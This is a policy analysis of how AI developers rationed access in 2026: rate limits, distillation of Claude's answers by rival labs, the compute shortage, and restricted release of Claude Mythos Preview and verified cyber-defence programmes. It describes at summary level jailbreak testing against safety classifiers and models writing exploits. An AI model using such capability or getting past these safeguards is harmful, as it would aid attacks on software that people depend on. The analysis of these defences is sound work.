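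### Sixteen million exchanges

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three rival developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account. The limit in the example above would allow that many exchanges from one account in less than 12 minutes.

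Anthropic responded by building classifiers to detect such copying and to find groups of accounts acting together. It shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, and began developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training another model. It did not announce lower rate limits, which would have hampered honest customers and which the copiers could have evaded by using more accounts.

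How much the copying helped is much less certain. Anthropic asserts that these developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but its counts of exchanges don't measure how much the developers' models improved. It attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek, under 1% of the total. So few answers are unlikely to explain most of what DeepSeek achieved. But a small set of well-chosen examples can be valuable in training, and DeepSeek may have copied from other companies or had exchanges that Anthropic didn't detect.

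Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with all three companies and supports American export controls on chips. It argues that people wrongly take these companies' progress as evidence that the controls don't work. The best test would be to train the same model with and without Claude's answers and compare the results, but only the accused companies could do that for their own models. Anthropic's figures are good evidence that account limits failed to prevent mass copying, but until somebody runs a comparable experiment, they are weak evidence of how much the copying narrowed the gap.

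### What providers allow, and to whom

The three main American providers all sort API customers into tiers, but they promote them in different ways.

| Provider | Standard paid tiers | What moves a customer up | Monthly spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Start, Build, Scale | Usage history and account standing | $500, $1,000, $200,000 |
| OpenAI | Build, Launch, Grow | Total purchases of credit | Set for each organisation |
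| Google | Tiers 1, 2 and 3 | Total spending and time since first payment | $250, $2,000, $20,000 to over $100,000 |

OpenAI raises a customer's rate limits automatically once the customer has bought enough credit. *OpenAI API Rate Limits* (Cable, 2026) reports that a new organisation can send 5,000 requests and a million tokens a minute to the flagship models, and that $500 of purchases raises this to 15,000 requests and 40 million tokens. Google's customers reach the top tier after paying $1,000, but no sooner than 30 days after their first payment. Anthropic does not sell higher limits, according to its *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, but customers who use at least half of their allowance can ask for more.

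For a small customer, the monthly spending cap usually matters more than the limit per minute. Anthropic's lowest standard limits allow 100,000 output tokens a minute from its Fable models. At $30 per million output tokens, about what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, a customer producing text at that rate would reach a $500 monthly cap in under three hours and then have to wait for the next month or a higher cap.

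Large customers can pay to avoid most rate limits and usage caps. Anthropic negotiates limits individually with its biggest clients, and OpenAI sells reserved capacity. Individuals can also pay for more usage, but they choose between fixed plans, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT subscriptions at $20 and $200 a month.

Price, like a cap, mainly hinders large-scale use. Suppose that searching a program for security flaws takes a million tokens of output. At $30 per million tokens, a volunteer could check one program for $30, while a criminal would pay $300,000 to check ten thousand. But a hospital group with ten thousand programs to protect would also pay $300,000. The criminal could instead pay $40,000 to use an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.6, which its developer offered at $4 per million tokens. A high price on one model therefore slows large-scale misuse only to the extent that cheaper models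 are worse at the task.

### Safety, capacity and cost

All three companies give misuse as a reason for their limits, alongside fairness between customers and the load on their computers. Misuse here includes more than harm to the public. OpenAI's example is somebody flooding the API with requests to overload it, which threatens OpenAI's own service. Anthropic sets low starting limits for new customers partly to guard against fraud. OpenAI addresses public safety more directly when it advises companies that build on its models to cap each user's requests and to be careful about offering automated posting on social media.

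Some rules make sense only as ways to manage server load. OpenAI tells customers who already send a million tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes, which gives its servers time to adjust. A customer could still go from one million to 40 million tokens a minute in a little over two hours, so the rule hardly limits what anyone can do with a model in a day.

Other rules could be meant either to limit risk or to ration computing power. Anthropic's lowest standard tier lets customers exchange only a quarter as much text per minute with its Fable models as with Claude Opus 5.5. The Fable models are more capable, so caution might explain the difference, but a shortage of computing power would explain it equally well.

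In July 2025, Anthropic announced two weekly caps for Claude subscribers, one for all models together and one for Claude Opus 4, in addition to an existing limit that reset every five hours (The Decoder, *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August*). Anthropic estimated that subscribers would get 40 to 80 hours a week of Claude Sonnet 4. A programmer working normal hours was therefore unlikely to hit the cap, but one who left the model running all 168 hours of the week would.

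Anthropic expected the caps to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. In the announcement quoted by Willison (2025), the company wrote that one customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Anthropic also complained of people sharing accounts and reselling access in its email to subscribers, which the forum user tankenmate (2025) posted in *Anthropic introduces new weekly limits for paid subs*. Neither source mentions dangerous capabilities. Anthropic was mainly protecting its capacity and margins, though a cap on round-the-clock use would also hinder anyone running a large automated attack from a single subscription.

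### The computing shortage of 2026

Demand rose sharply in early 2026, largely because of tools that let models write software. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* reports that weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, quadrupled between January and March. Amazon said that limited capacity had held back its growth, and OpenAI's finance chief said the company was passing up opportunities because it lacked computing power. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by April. Parekh quotes a press report in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he hoped such growth would not continue because it was "too hard to handle".

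Anthropic rationed its service from late March by tightening subscribers' limits on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time, according to *Anthropic's Capacity Crisis* (LongYield, 2026). GitHub stopped accepting new customers for Copilot in April. Services also broke down more often. *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (ICTbusiness) cites data from Ookla, a network analysis company, which counted days when complaints about four major AI apps were more than ten times their usual level. Ookla counted six in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 a year later, 39 of them for Claude.

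In May, Anthropic agreed to use computing capacity from SpaceX. Futurepedia's *Your Claude limits just doubled* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its limits and dropped the peak-hour cuts at the same time. These changes did not have to wait for a safety test or a round of repairs.

The relief was only partial. In late August, OpenAI restored a five-hour cap that it had removed for some ChatGPT subscribers earlier in the summer, according to The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026). In October, dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reported that Anthropic was still struggling to get enough capacity from cloud companies. The signs were mixed by the end of November. Parekh reported that Anthropic was returning some rented chips and that SpaceX had cut its rents, and The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers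 They Don’t Need* reported that some brokers thought some start-ups had rented too much.

### Did demand outgrow supply?

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) is the most careful attempt to measure the shortage. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla calculated how much text the world's newest Nvidia chips, about 40% of total AI computing power, could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6. They first worked out how long the chips would take to do the arithmetic and to move the data, then corrected the result using 111 real test runs of a nearly identical model. The answer depended heavily on how much the model had to read before it replied:

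| Text read per 1,000 tokens of output | World output, tokens per second |
|---|---:|
| 8,000 tokens, an ordinary request | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens, typical of coding agents | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens, a long coding session | 500 million |

One estimate puts demand between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second, based partly on a scenario in which every software engineer who used AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. For ordinary requests, the chips could therefore still produce at least five times as many tokens as people wanted, but they might already fall far short for long coding sessions.

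The growth rates are more worrying than the levels. Emberson and Sevilla estimated that supply was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold, so the ratio of demand to supply was rising about 2.9-fold a year. At that pace, a fivefold surplus would disappear in about 18 months. The demand figure rests on rough proxies, such as the number of tokens Google processes, which mix large and small models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the analysis informal and says it represents only its authors' views. Supply may also be growing faster than the 3.4-fold estimate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives a November estimate that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, because there were more chips and both chips and software had become more efficient, but that is still less than half the estimated growth in demand.

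### Whether scarcity slowed diffusion

In a November 2026 survey by the research firm Futurum, 62% of companies using Claude said that limits or a lack of capacity had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. Nick Patience, who published the results, did not give the number of companies, and "slowed or blocked" could mean a ten-minute wait or a lost afternoon. Even so, the limits affected companies in many industries at once, whereas Italy's closure of ChatGPT affected one country for four weeks. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that many companies were also balking at the cost of AI, a complaint that OpenAI's chief executive called the fairest criticism of the technology.

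The shortage of computing power therefore probably reduced total AI use in 2026 more than any deliberate restriction did, but it mostly reduced how much people used models they already had access to. A company that hits its limit at noon can use the model again in the evening or switch to another provider. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that much of the world's AI computing power lies outside the top laboratories, so a shortage at Anthropic need not be a shortage everywhere. A limit that gives everybody a little access every day is a poor way to keep a dangerous ability from people who do not have it.

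Emberson and Sevilla expect a lasting shortage to raise the price of the largest models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. They expect the smaller models to match today's best quickly as efficiency improves. Scarcity would then delay access to each new level of capability for people who cannot pay, while large companies and well-funded criminals would get it first. Defenders such as hospitals and volunteer programmers are often short of money, so scarcity would have nearly the opposite effect of a policy that gives defenders a head start.

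None of this evidence isolates the effect of rate limits on diffusion. The surveys record annoyance, and Epoch AI's estimates concern the world's total capacity. Researchers could learn much more from providers' records. Anthropic's peak-hour limits applied from 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. in New York, which is 9 p.m. to 3 a.m. in Tokyo, so researchers could compare how much American and Japanese office workers used Claude before late March, during the cuts and after May. They would also need data from rival providers, to see whether people who hit a limit gave up or switched to another provider, and a measure of what users accomplished as well as how much text they produced.

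The useful figures on misuse would be how many accounts each abusive group controlled, how much a new account cost, and how soon the group resumed work after losing one. If a banned group returns within an hour, a cap on each account has barely delayed it.

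## Claude Mythos Preview: access for selected defenders first

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations generous access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair widely used software before attackers had a comparable model. Nobody else got access, whereas a rate limit lets every customer use a model a little.

### Why Anthropic held the model back

To break into a computer through faulty software, an attacker usually first finds a vulnerability, a mistake in the program that weakens its security. The attacker then writes an exploit, which is code that uses the mistake to crash the machine or take control of it. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding vulnerabilities but rarely managed to exploit them.

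*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares how well Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 wrote exploits for Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla had since patched. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Writing exploits also took less expertise than before. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to take over a program remotely, and had a complete exploit the next morning.

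Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this. The ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Other developers were pursuing the same improvements, so they were likely to reach it too. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), written by members of the same team, gives exploit development as one of the main reasons for the limited release.

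Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compare the models to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers, as some people had feared, but they are now a standard defensive tool. The danger is in the transition, when attackers can exploit old mistakes faster than anyone can fix them. At the time of the announcement, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview found.

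Anthropic also had no filter it trusted to block dangerous requests to a model this capable. It planned to test new safeguards on a less capable Opus model first, and hoped to eventually offer models of this class to everyone.

### How Project Glasswing worked

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself. The others were the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Most of the launch partners make software or equipment that others rely on, so one repair by Microsoft or the Linux developers can protect many hospitals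 and banks that never use the model.

Most organisations had to wait for an invitation. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) describes a list of approved customers, whom Amazon's account teams would contact. Volunteers who maintain open-source software could apply through a separate programme.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output. Carlini and colleagues had spent just under $20,000 on about a thousand runs looking for vulnerabilities in the operating system OpenBSD. At that cost, $100 million would pay for about 5,000 searches of the same size. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, which needed people to deal with the model's findings.

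Participants could use the model to search their own code and open-source code for vulnerabilities, test finished programs without their source code, protect their computers, and carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks to find a system's weak points. They agreed to share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

The announcement did not explain how Anthropic would monitor the participants. In June, Anthropic began keeping all business traffic to models of this class for 30 days to check it for misuse. News outlets reported that people outside the programme had gained access to Mythos Preview without authorisation.

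### From invitation to application

On 2 June, eight weeks after the launch, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that many came from industries with little representation in the first group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also received access.

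A week later, Anthropic released one new model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had separate AI systems, called classifiers, checking each request. If a classifier detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Glasswing participants got Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber safeguards. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview.

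On 2 June, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later, on 9 June, it judged its new classifiers ready. The work on them was presumably almost finished by 2 June. As evidence, Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past the safeguards on any request, and had found none. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic conceded that it probably could not rule out such methods entirely, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch.

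A US government order soon took both models offline temporarily. In August, Anthropic began offering the results of Mythos 5's work to people who could not use the model directly. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security, which returns a list of vulnerabilities and suggested repairs. Customers cannot ask the model for an exploit, because the product never passes their instructions to it. Security companies began building Mythos 5 into their products in a similar way.

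In September, Anthropic also loosened the restrictions on the public version, Claude Fable 5.1, letting it look for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocking it from writing exploits. Mythos 5.1, the version for vetted users, was at first open only to a set of US organisations.

On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing and an older program for security professionals into an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. Claude Mythos 5.2 became available in all three tiers in November. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the model at $8 and $40 per million tokens, 68% less than Mythos Preview.

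### Who qualifies, and for what

Applicants prove their identity and describe their security work through an online portal. Their tier determines which safeguards Anthropic relaxes, according to the company's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations that do security work | Testing firms and organisations' own attack-simulation teams | Organisations authorised to test critical systems |
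| What it unlocks | Malware analysis, response to attacks, confirming that a vulnerability is real | Penetration testing and exploit development | Tests of power grids, flight systems or bank transfers, and research on the most severe techniques |
| Approved users | No default limit for an organisation | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

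An independent researcher can get Defense Access with a paid Claude plan and a passport or other official photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team Access requires evidence of professional work. An established testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm needs at least a year in business, two certified testers and a recent report, contract or client reference. An organisation applying for Specialized Access must explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access, and Anthropic and the US government review every application together. Existing Glasswing participants move into this top tier without a new review for current models.

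Anthropic forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage, among other things, at every tier. Approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems, so a security firm needs separate permission to serve clients. Anthropic also considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access, and is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

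By autumn, whether a model had these safeguards on mattered more than whether it was called Mythos. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete simulated attacks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had reported 29.2% for Mythos Preview on the same benchmark in June, though the tasks may have changed since. Anyone could use Opus 5.5 with its safeguards on, so the public had a model that was probably much better at hacking than the one Anthropic had withheld in April, and depended on classifiers to keep criminals from using that ability.

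### OpenAI's wider programme

OpenAI had relied on such safeguards from the start. Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense* reports that in April the company opened GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for defensive work, to thousands of developers. Later that month it released its new flagship, GPT-5.5, to the public with standard safeguards. A scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber let defenders who proved their identity use the same model with fewer refusals. A third version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, went to a smaller group in May.

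OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difference with a publicly known vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for it. With Trusted Access, the model wrote a demonstration that a defender could run on a test machine, but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote code for attacking live websites, though in OpenAI's example it ran that code only against a test service. OpenAI had made this first version more permissive but had not tried to make it much more capable. According to OpenAI, the full version released in June scored 85.6% on the CyberGym benchmark, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5.

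OpenAI made these models part of a larger initiative, Daybreak, which combines them with its coding tools to find and repair vulnerabilities. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes it as more open than Anthropic's programme but still carefully controlled. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that in June OpenAI began letting approved security companies use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access in services for their customers. This matters for a small hospital, which is more likely to have a security supplier than its own specialists.

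In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two access tiers and a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI has also committed $1 billion to subsidised access over six months for groups such as local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks and nonprofits. That is ten times the credits Anthropic offered in April. Both amounts are based on the companies' own prices and are a poor measure of how many repairs they paid for.

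OpenAI's programme reached far more defenders in April than Anthropic's. But it also made a capable model available to every attacker, so it depended on the safeguards working from the first day. Restricting access gave Anthropic two months to improve its safeguards. OpenAI evidently saw limits to wide availability too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that, days before the August expansion, OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, because it had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

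### How exceptional was Mythos Preview?

Sceptics suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched it on several benchmarks and that GPT-5.5's public release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and reached one conclusion about the model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities and a different one about its ability to find them.

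For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cyber version of its capabilities index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), so a typical leading model would have reached its score around November. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some of the sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview that was about equal to it, but Glasswing participants received a stronger one. Others had relied on benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum, which hid the difference between them.

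The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is weaker. Companies in Glasswing reported many more serious vulnerabilities after April, but they were also spending far more on the search, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The project's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than the earlier tools.

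Epoch AI also cites a claim by the security start-up AISLE that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. How much this proves depends on how much help those models received, which Epoch AI's article does not specify. If testers show a model the twenty faulty lines and ask what is wrong with them, they have already done most of the search. The model could also flag thousands of harmless passages as faulty, so a fair test has to include harmless code.

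Mythos Preview also had help, but much less. Carlini and colleagues gave it a whole program with its source code and essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. They had Claude rank the files by how likely they were to contain one, and pointed each copy of the model at a different file. The model then had to identify a possible vulnerability, run the program to test its suspicion and write a report, which another copy checked. If small models could do all this at a similar cost and with as few false alarms, AISLE's claim would seriously weaken the case for restricting Mythos Preview as a bug finder. Small models' ability to recognise known vulnerabilities shows only that they can do one part of the job.

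Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was mostly in judging which ones were real and serious. That can still save defenders a lot of time, because otherwise a person has to check each report.

### GPT-5.5 in the same tests

AISI tested both companies' models on two simulated computer networks. The first, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The second, "Cooling Tower", imitates an industrial system. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the results for the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI received. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview.

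| Model | "The Last Ones" completed | "Cooling Tower" completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

Ten attempts are too few to measure the gap precisely. If GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview were equally good at "The Last Ones", chance would produce a difference at least this large more than a third of the time. Mythos Preview also did better on "Cooling Tower" and on Epoch AI's index, so it was probably the better attacker. But GPT-5.5 was close behind, and it became publicly available about two weeks after Anthropic announced Glasswing.

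Neither model faced a realistic defence, because AISI's networks had no staff watching for intruders and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The tests show that both models could take over a small, badly protected network, like those of many real organisations, once they had a way in. The tests do not show how either model would perform against a well-defended bank.

### What one company's restraint could achieve

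GPT-5.5 was roughly four months of ordinary progress behind Mythos Preview at developing exploits, according to Epoch AI's figures. If OpenAI had released its models without safeguards, Anthropic's restriction would probably have delayed attackers by a few months at most. It might have hardly delayed them in finding vulnerabilities, which older models were already good at.

OpenAI also restricted exploit writing, so a criminal who wanted that help from GPT-5.5 had to get past its safeguards or pass as a defender. The delay therefore came from the two companies' different restrictions, and a third company with a comparable model could have ended it. Anthropic expected many developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months of June, and warned that some might release them without safeguards.

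Anthropic largely controlled when its own restriction ended. It released a filtered version of a comparable model to the public after nine weeks and allowed that line of models to search for vulnerabilities after about five months. Ordinary users still cannot get exploits from these models. Anthropic attributes each step to better safeguards. Competition may also have sped up the process, since OpenAI was already selling a nearly comparable model to everyone, but Anthropic did not mention this in its announcements.

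By withholding the model, Anthropic also warned software makers and governments about the new capability before most attackers could use it. Its claim about the danger was more credible because it was holding back a product it could have sold. If Anthropic had issued a warning without restricting the model, attackers would have had access to it the same day.

### Who should choose the first defenders?

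Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that these programmes let AI companies decide which defenders get the best tools. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company with access can build products its competitors cannot match, and the AI company gains paying customers while keeping its reputation for caution. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the launch partners, sell security products in competition with firms Anthropic left out. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also partners, sell access to Claude through their cloud services.

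Anthropic said it chose organisations by how much damage an attack on their software could do. It estimated that, for most of the 150 added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, and suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually run projects like Glasswing.

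The criterion is sensible and explains why a maker of operating systems came before a single hospital. But outsiders could not check how Anthropic applied it. The company declined to name the organisations it added in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The criterion also favours organisations with many users over those with few people to protect them, such as a small water utility running old software that no large company maintains.

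The October tiers address part of the objection, because their requirements are public and anyone who meets them can apply. Anthropic still decides who gets access and can withdraw it at its sole discretion. The US government now takes part in reviewing applications for the most sensitive work, including when a foreign electricity company wants to test its own grid.

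## What defenders did with early access to Mythos

The large software firms that received Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 then disclosed far more security flaws in their own products than before, usually with a fix. Public models were improving at the same time, so the restricted model probably explains only part of the increase. Volunteers who maintain open-source software lacked comparable staff, and by November they had fixed only a small share of the flaws Anthropic reported to them.

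### Firms with access and firms without it

The most thorough study of Project Glasswing's results is *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), by Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London. It compares American firms that got the model first with firms that Anthropic's terms exclude because they or their majority owners are in China or Russia. In practice, the comparison is with Chinese firms, because Russian firms seldom publish flaws in the international system and the nine that Mosk could add contributed only ten flaws.

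That system gives each publicly disclosed flaw a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier. Each CVE record shows when the flaw became public, whose product it affects and often who found it. Mosk gathered all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 flaws that appeared only in China's national database. Two catalogues of known attacks showed which of these flaws attackers had used.

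The main comparison runs from six months before the launch to six months after it. It covers 267 Chinese firms and 13 firms with access, namely the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. In slightly simplified notation, Mosk estimated

log(1 + Nᵢₜ) = αᵢ + δₜ + β × Accessᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here N is the number of flaws that firm i disclosed in month t. α accounts for each firm's usual level, δ for anything that affected all firms in a given month, and ε for chance. Access is 1 once a firm has the model and 0 otherwise, so β measures how much more disclosures grew at the firms with access than at the Chinese firms. Mosk estimated β at 0.784, an increase of about 120%. The average firm with access had disclosed 29 flaws a month before the launch, so this is about 36 more each month.

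The firms' disclosures of high-impact flaws, those that allow more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150%, so trivial bugs do not account for these totals. Disclosures of flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network without a password roughly doubled. Disclosures also roughly doubled for flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check. A model can find these only by working out what the software is supposed to do.

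Mosk also considered whether the firms were just clearing a backlog of old reports. A firm usually reserves an identifier when it confirms a flaw and publishes the record later. The median time between reservation and publication fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than 90 days did not change. Most of the additional flaws therefore seem to have been new discoveries.

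### How much of the increase was due to Mythos Preview

The estimate varies a good deal with the comparison:

| Comparison | Increase in disclosures at firms with access |
|---|---:|
| 267 Chinese firms | 120% |
| The same firms, allowing for the earlier trend at firms with access | 99% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms that Mosk identified by name | about 90% |
| 267 Chinese firms, allowing for the release of Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% |
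| 26 large firms outside China, to May 2026 only | 40% |
| 267 Chinese firms, with an imaginary launch in April 2025 | no clear change |

With only thirteen firms, one or two giants could dominate the result, so Mosk estimated the effect separately for each firm and tested the average. This gave a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 240%. Leaving out any one firm gave an increase of between 100% and 139%. The firms still differed widely. Google went from 70 disclosures a month before the launch to 671 between June and September, while the Linux Foundation barely changed. JPMorganChase had no CVEs, so the study can't show what the bank did with its access.

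The Chinese firms are an awkward match. Five of them disclosed about two thirds of the group's flaws, and three of those five (Tenda, TOTOLINK and TP-Link) are best known for routers. The average Chinese firm disclosed about 0.6 flaws a month, and adding 1 to N distorts the equation much more when N is small. Doubling from one flaw to two raises log(1 + N) by 0.41, but doubling from 29 to 58 raises it by 0.68. The equation would therefore have shown an effect of access even if every firm in the study had doubled its disclosures. Mosk's second method avoids this problem by working with the counts directly, and it gives an even larger effect, about a threefold rise. It also gives Google and Microsoft more weight.

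Chinese disclosures could have fallen for other reasons, which would make the firms with access look better by comparison. VulDB, an independent service that issues many of the identifiers for Chinese products, issued 172 in April and 18 in July. But its numbers recovered in August, and the Chinese firms' total rose from 157 flaws per month before the launch to 193 per month after it. Mosk found no sign that Chinese authorities had begun to withhold flaws, though public records would not include flaws that never reached a database.

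A more serious difficulty is that Anthropic and OpenAI released other models in the same months, Claude Opus 4.6 in February and GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Chinese firms could use neither, so the 120% partly measures the lead of American models in general. Adjusting for Opus 4.6 lowers the estimate to 63%. That may be too low, because the launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, and the adjusted equation counts everything that changed that month as an effect of Opus 4.6. Mosk made no similar adjustment for GPT-5.5.

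The 26 large firms outside China, among them Oracle, Adobe and Intel, are a better comparison because they could buy the public American models. Compared with them, the increase was only 40%. But some of the 26 may have been among the unnamed organisations that Anthropic admitted in April, in which case 40% is also too low. Mosk ended this comparison in May because more of the 26 may have been among the unnamed organisations that joined in June. Oracle's disclosures then rose from 67 a month to 719, and outsiders can't tell which model the company was using.

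The firms' own security teams found about 4 flaws a month per firm before the launch and 32 after it, an eightfold increase that fits Mosk's explanation well. The best reason for caution is that outsiders' finds also tripled, from 18 a month to 54, and added more to the total than the firms' own teams did. Some of these outsiders worked for organisations with access, but individuals with no stated employer mostly did not have it, and their finds tripled too, from 11 to 33. These individuals were presumably using public models, or competing harder because of them.

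Even the rise in internal finds may partly reflect changes in how firms record flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, notes that some browser makers don't assign CVE numbers to flaws their own staff discover. A firm that started doing so in spring 2026 would appear to find more of them. The estimates of 40% and 63% are probably the best guide to what Mythos Preview added, but both are imprecise. The 95% interval for the 63% estimate runs from about 3% to 158%.

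### Outside researchers looked elsewhere

Many people who search for flaws in big firms' software work for themselves and earn a bounty for each valid report. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams with at least one credited find in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the code of firms with early access reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They were no more likely to stop reporting altogether.

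Mosk concludes that the firms' own AI-assisted searches had reduced the rewards of looking for flaws in their code, so the researchers looked elsewhere. Companies without the model benefited indirectly, because people who used to search Google's code now had more time for theirs. But the drop was small, at about one flaw per person every two years among researchers who had done most of their earlier work on these firms' code. Part of it may continue a decline that began in 2025.

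The 57% also covers only people who were active in 2024. Over the same months, reports from people with no credit in 2024 quadrupled at the firms with access, and those firms received more outside reports overall. The researchers active in 2024 may have lost out to newcomers using public AI tools as much as to the firms' own teams.

### Why the exploited share fell

Finding flaws protects people only if attackers would otherwise have used them. Mosk's figures look encouraging at first. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the flaws in these firms' products within a month of publication. Afterwards, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the share for Chinese firms. Most of the drop was in zero-days, flaws that attackers were already using when the maker disclosed them.

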